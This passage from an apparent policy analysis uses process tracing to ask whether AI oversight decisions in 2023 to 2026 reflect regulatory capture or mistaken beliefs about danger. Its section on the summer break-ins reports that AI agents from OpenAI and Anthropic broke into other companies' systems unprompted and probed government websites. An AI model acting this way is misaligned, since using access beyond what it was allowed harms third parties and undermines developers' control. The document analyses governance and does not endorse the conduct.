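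Such a survey could also set an upper limit on how many votes mistaken beliefs about the danger might explain. Suppose 100 legislators vote against a safety bill, and in a confidential survey beforehand 70 said the danger was low and 30 said it was high. If those 30 answered honestly, underestimating the danger could explain at most 70 of the votes. The true number would probably be lower, since some of the 70 would have opposed the bill whatever they thought of the danger, and others may have got their low estimate from a company that knew it was false. The 30 might still have been wrong about what the bill would cost or achieve.

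## The order of events in AI oversight, 2023 to 2026

Insiders disagree about why governments have gone easy on AI companies, but they can usually agree on the dates of the decisions. Political scientists use dates in a method called process tracing. The researcher reconstructs how a single decision came about, step by step, and looks for events that one explanation predicts and another doesn't. For a decision about AI, the record should include:

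- what officials knew about the danger, and when they learned it;
- what each company had asked for, since companies often disagree;
- what the government decided;
- what reason officials gave at the time.

If officials are honestly mistaken, new evidence of danger should lead them to adopt stricter rules even if companies' wishes haven't changed. If companies have captured them, policy should change when those wishes do, even without new evidence.

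| | Companies want the same as before | Companies want something different |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | Neither explanation predicts a change | Capture predicts a change |
| New evidence | Mistaken belief predicts a change | Both predict a change |

When the evidence and the companies' wishes change at the same time, a researcher can't tell from the order of events which one caused the decision.

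The test has a weakness even when only one of them changes. In the earlier worked example, bad news led a captured official to tighten the rules as much as an honest one did, so a stricter rule after an alarming discovery is weak evidence of honesty. A rule that gets weaker right after companies object, with no new sign that the technology is safe, is better evidence of capture, although the companies may have had a good argument.

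### California's veto and the law that followed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with the bill's author that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve".

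He objected mainly to the bill's design. He thought it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model in a risky setting.

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which, like SB 1047, singles out models by the amount of computation used to train them (more than 10²⁶ operations). It puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If a focus on the largest models made SB 1047 unacceptable, it should have counted against SB 53 too. The big difference was that SB 53 required much less, chiefly that developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom could sincerely have thought that a badly drawn threshold matters less in a law with light duties.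 But how much a bill required of developers seems to have mattered more to him than his veto message suggested.

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. She had vocally opposed the bill, and her AI startup had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). The newsletter thezvi rejected the idea that Newsom had found the bill insufficiently comprehensive, and argued that lobbying and political calculation were a more believable explanation for the veto.

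SB 53 gives that suspicion some support, but it doesn't show that companies caused the veto. Newsom mentioned in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, and a governor might protect a large local industry without any lobbying. His decision to sign SB 53 in 2025 doesn't show that he had learned something, either. He had new advice, since Li's group had by then recommended more transparency, but the companies' position had also changed. Anthropic had endorsed the new bill, which was far less demanding for developers than the old one.

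### Federal policy in 2025

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry, to make companies share the safety test results of their most powerful models. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The obvious change was in who held the office. No one had discovered that the models were safe, and the companies hadn't suddenly changed their minds about the order, which TAG24's *Trump calls off signing of AI executive order* describes as fairly friendly to industry. The Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, so anyone who wants to explain it by capture has to look at how the promise got into the platform more than at events in January 2025.

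That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. This was a clear defeat for several large developers, which had wanted a single national policy. In December Trump pursued much the same aim without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and that cut off some broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The companies wanted roughly the same thing in December as in July, and there was no new evidence that state rules were unnecessary. The order is what we would expect whether Trump had always thought such rules harmful or was doing the industry a favour.

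How the administration applied the order may be more revealing. In May 2026, Semafor reported that OpenAI was pushing for state regulation and that the White House had approved this, despite the order. If so, officials relaxed their opposition to state rules when a large developer wanted them, as the capture explanation predicts. But the report relies on anonymous sources, and by then officials also had new reasons to worry about AI.

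### The states and the European Union

Colorado backed down under pressure. Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the suit, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed important safety and testing requirements.

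The sequence looks like the capture by threat that Dal Bó and Di Tella modelled. But Polis publicly expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it in 2024, long before the lawsuit, so the suit may have only hastened a change he already wanted. Knowing how far the replacement had progressed before xAI sued would help distinguish between these explanations.

Illinois went in the opposite direction and now requires safety audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, attributes a wave of state laws, including the Illinois audit requirement, partly to concern about more powerful models and recent break-ins by AI agents. This fits the view that officials learn from evidence, but only if legislators added the requirement after the break-ins. If they also did so over the objections of developers that had opposed it all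 along, the Illinois law would be good evidence of learning.

A lack of capacity, rather than capture or a mistaken belief, may explain the European Union's delay. Its AI Act was due to impose duties in August 2026 on "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the European Commission refused. That November, although the companies hadn't changed their request, the Commission proposed postponing the duties by up to 16 months, and the EU adopted a delay in 2026. The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. Company engineers help write such standards, however, so it would be worth checking who delayed them.

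Officials in Illinois, Colorado, Washington and Brussels had access to much the same research on AI but moved in different directions. Some of the difference must come from something other than the evidence, perhaps the companies they deal with, their views on regulation or the laws they started with.

### What officials said before and after Mythos

In 2025, senior American officials spoke dismissively of AI safety. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the government's AI Safety Institute and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, quotes both men. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* quotes Trump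 as saying in July that the country had to let the AI "baby" thrive and couldn't stop it with "foolish rules".

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Three days later, according to GZERO Media, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell hastily gathered finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks. Vance also sounded different on a call with the heads of the biggest AI companies. He worried about attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and told them, "We all need to work together on this," according to the Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*.

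This is some of the best evidence that American officials learned something about AI. They reacted within days, in a way most developers hadn't asked for. They also had little reason to favour Anthropic by believing it, because the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" and the two sides were fighting in court. When White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Bessent met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 17 April, one aim was to work out how much of what he said was nonsense, a Trump adviser told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Soon afterwards the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120.

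The officials also had other reasons to act. *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) reports growing concern in the banking industry, which had its own interest in protection from hackers. GZERO Media suggests the White House wanted access to the model and that voters were turning against AI. The Week's *AI* lists Mythos as the first of three changes behind the shift in policy. But only Mythos explains why Bessent called in the bankers when he did.

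Much of the information came from companies with something at stake. Anthropic provided some of it about its own model. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon also took concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent. Warnings like these may be accurate, but officials who rely on them depend on companies to provide them.

Vance seems to have changed his mind about the danger much more than about regulation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that by September he was praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This is a problem for a simple version of the mistaken-belief explanation. If Vance had opposed binding rules only because he thought AI was harmless, he should have begun to support them once he was alarmed. He may instead believe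 that rules do more harm than good, or he may have other reasons.

Other officials moved toward stricter rules and then quickly retreated. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", meaning government approval before sale. After colleagues played this down, he said that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports both remarks. The danger had not changed in between, so his retreat probably reflected his colleagues' reaction more than a change in his own estimate of the risk.

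### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

In the weeks after Mythos, the White House drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity.

| 2026 | What officials had learned | What companies wanted | What the White House did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos could find and exploit serious software flaws | Anthropic wanted to give more companies access | Warned banks and opposed wider access |
| Early May | An OpenAI model had similar abilities | Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to early government access | Considered compulsory review, then drafted a voluntary one |
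| 21 May | No reported change | The heads of Meta and xAI objected, while OpenAI reportedly approved | Cancelled the signing |
| 2 June | No reported change | Some wanted a 14-day review window | Signed an order with a 30-day window |

The draft was mild. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days early, so that officials could find and fix weaknesses. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the draft explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The White House invited chief executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some were already in the air.

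Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which relays Washington Post reporting, says officials had briefed Sacks earlier that week. He had told them he could accept the order but wanted a shorter review window.

This is a much better test than most, because policy changed overnight, between Wednesday and Thursday, while the evidence and the danger from Mythos stayed the same. What Trump had heard from the industry had changed, so the timing favours capture.

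There is reason for caution, though, because the industry was split. Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order. VKTR, a trade publication, later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed back against the June version, but a company can support voluntary review and still worry that it will become compulsory. At most, then, some companies got their way over others.

Trump also disliked regulation before the calls. A source told Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that he "just hates regulation". If so, the calls may only have drawn his attention to a text he would have rejected anyway.

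The callers also argued that companies would feel forced to join a voluntary scheme, and Sacks warned that reviews could delay even small updates to existing models. White House officials replied that small updates weren't covered. If Trump believed Sacks on this point and the officials were right, he made a factual mistake about his own order, not about AI.

Twelve days later Trump signed nearly the same text without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026). The main change cut the review window from 90 days to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says some industry officials had wanted 14. They therefore got 60 of the 76 days they wanted cut, or 79%, but much less than they would have gained from having no order at all. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to be Vance's counsel, called the result a "minor win" for the industry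 and pointed out that the government would still decide which models the order covered.

Peltzman's vote-seeking official would produce a compromise like this, but so would an honest official who thought that 90 days was too long. Developers released six models in one recent three-month period, so a 90-day review could have left several waiting at once. Most of the big developers had also agreed by then to let the Commerce Department test their models. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Mythos did very little to change the administration's overall approach. That seems slightly too strong. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as a notable turn toward testing models before release, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes a free-market critic who feared that the order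 would give officials new ways to control the technology.

The cancellation alone can't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture, which requires industry to redirect policy consistently or repeatedly. Frazier and Rozenshtein think that Trump's AI policy depends on whoever spoke to him last. If they're right, there will be many sudden changes like this one, and only a count of who benefited from them would show a pattern.

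### Competition with China

Trump said publicly that he cancelled the order because the United States was leading China and he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". If he understood the danger and accepted it to protect the lead, he made a deliberate trade-off.

Concern about China can also be a reason for stronger oversight. Mint reports that some officials wanted the review process because they feared that China would use newly released models to attack American infrastructure. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his technology chief, Emil Michael, pushed for tighter restrictions on models like Mythos to keep them out of Chinese hands, according to TechCentral.ie. Sacks said on television in May that the "real issue" was the cyber abilities that Chinese models would soon have, and that the country should harden its systems. All of them wanted to beat China,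 but they disagreed on the factual question of whether early review would slow American companies more than it protected the country.

Chip sales to China are one test of whether the administration put the lead first when that would have cost a company money. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) sets out the licensing records.

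The government turned down a voluntary safety review because it might help China catch up, but approved the sale of advanced chips to China. Those decisions are hard to explain if officials cared only about keeping the lead over China, but easy to explain if they tended to do what certain companies asked. The chip decision also comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because a company plainly acted to get it and the administration's own goal of staying ahead can serve as a measure of the public interest.

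Defenders of the sales reconcile the decisions by arguing that China will remain dependent on American technology if it can buy American chips, and will build its own if it can't. Sacks had long wanted looser controls. If an official held this view before Huang began lobbying, that would be evidence that he believed it, perhaps mistakenly, while adopting it afterwards would be more suspicious. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted the shipments, so the policy had had less effect by then than either side expected.

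### The summer break-ins and the September accord

Mythos showed what people might do with a powerful model. In the summer of 2026, officials learned that models might also act without being asked, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. By late September, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had also probed government websites. Officials who had opposed rules because they believed models stay within their developers' limits should have reconsidered, so these incidents are a good test of whether officials learned from events.

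The administration's first response was a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation through which the leading AI companies would police themselves. Officials circulated the draft, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September, Axios reported that Trump had dismissed calls for guardrails and said that AI needed only a strong, smart president. Two weeks later, he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

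By then the companies had changed their position too. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. Three days later Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should control its pace and accept outside evaluators, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI endorsed his call to slow down. We therefore can't tell from the accord's timing whether Trump was responding to the break-ins, to the companies or to voters, who would go to the polls five weeks later.

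Officials had new facts by the time of the accord but used an old remedy. The accord asks companies to make sure that their models don't hack into or access technical systems unintentionally, so its drafters had evidently noticed the incidents. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. It says only that its measures might become law "over time". Crowell & Moring compare it with the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from similar companies in 2023, when the models were far less powerful.

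The accord was also weaker than what some of its signatories had publicly requested. Trump didn't propose the binding rules that OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for, which counts against the idea that these two companies dictate AI policy, at least if they were sincere. They may have asked for less in private, and AP notes that it was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. Or Trump may have listened to companies that wanted less. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry standards, and that the head of Microsoft attended the meeting but didn't sign.

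Successive drafts of the accord could settle this. If an early draft contained binding duties, the researcher would need to know who removed them. If OpenAI or Anthropic did, that would show that the company's public position was insincere. If Meta or Nvidia did, that would point to a split in the industry. If White House staff removed them over the companies' protests, that would be strong evidence that officials opposed such duties for their own reasons.

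The lack of a law by September proves little, because two months is a short time to write one. But the administration had shown in June, with its export controls on Anthropic, that it could move fast when it wanted to.

### After the midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, voters gave Democrats large majorities in both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The election put new pressure on politicians but gave them no new information about what AI models can do. Three days after the election, the White House cancelled a technology panel that included Zuckerberg and Huang (Rowe, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, 2026). The cancellation suggests that officials had become warier of being seen with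 technology executives, but it did not change regulation.

The clearest change in Congress concerned the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The original would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep stricter laws than the federal one and would expand incident reporting. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. Trahan may have learned from the summer's break-ins, or she may have needed fewer Republican votes after the election. Any notes or drafts she wrote between July and October would help show which, because the break-ins were public by then and her party hadn't yet won.

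By early December Congress had several proposals before it, including independent evaluation of advanced models, a compulsory "kill switch" and Senator Bernie Sanders' permanent ban on superintelligence. AP reports that lawmakers still hadn't decided whether federal rules should override state ones. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that she was more hopeful than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and several states had passed laws. Such political pressure could produce strict rules even if no legislator had changed their estimate of the danger.

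On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. They are supposed to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. If they treat the break-ins as serious and still recommend only voluntary measures, it will be less plausible that the administration's policy comes from underestimating the danger.

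Investigations by the new Congress may also produce better records than journalists have obtained. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that lawmakers will ask how the Commerce Department decided on chip licences and whether industry pressure played a part. The most useful records would be staff assessments, written before and after Huang's lobbying, of the risk of selling H200 chips to China. If staff thought the sales were dangerous throughout and their superiors approved them anyway, it would be very hard for those superiors to claim they didn't know about the danger.
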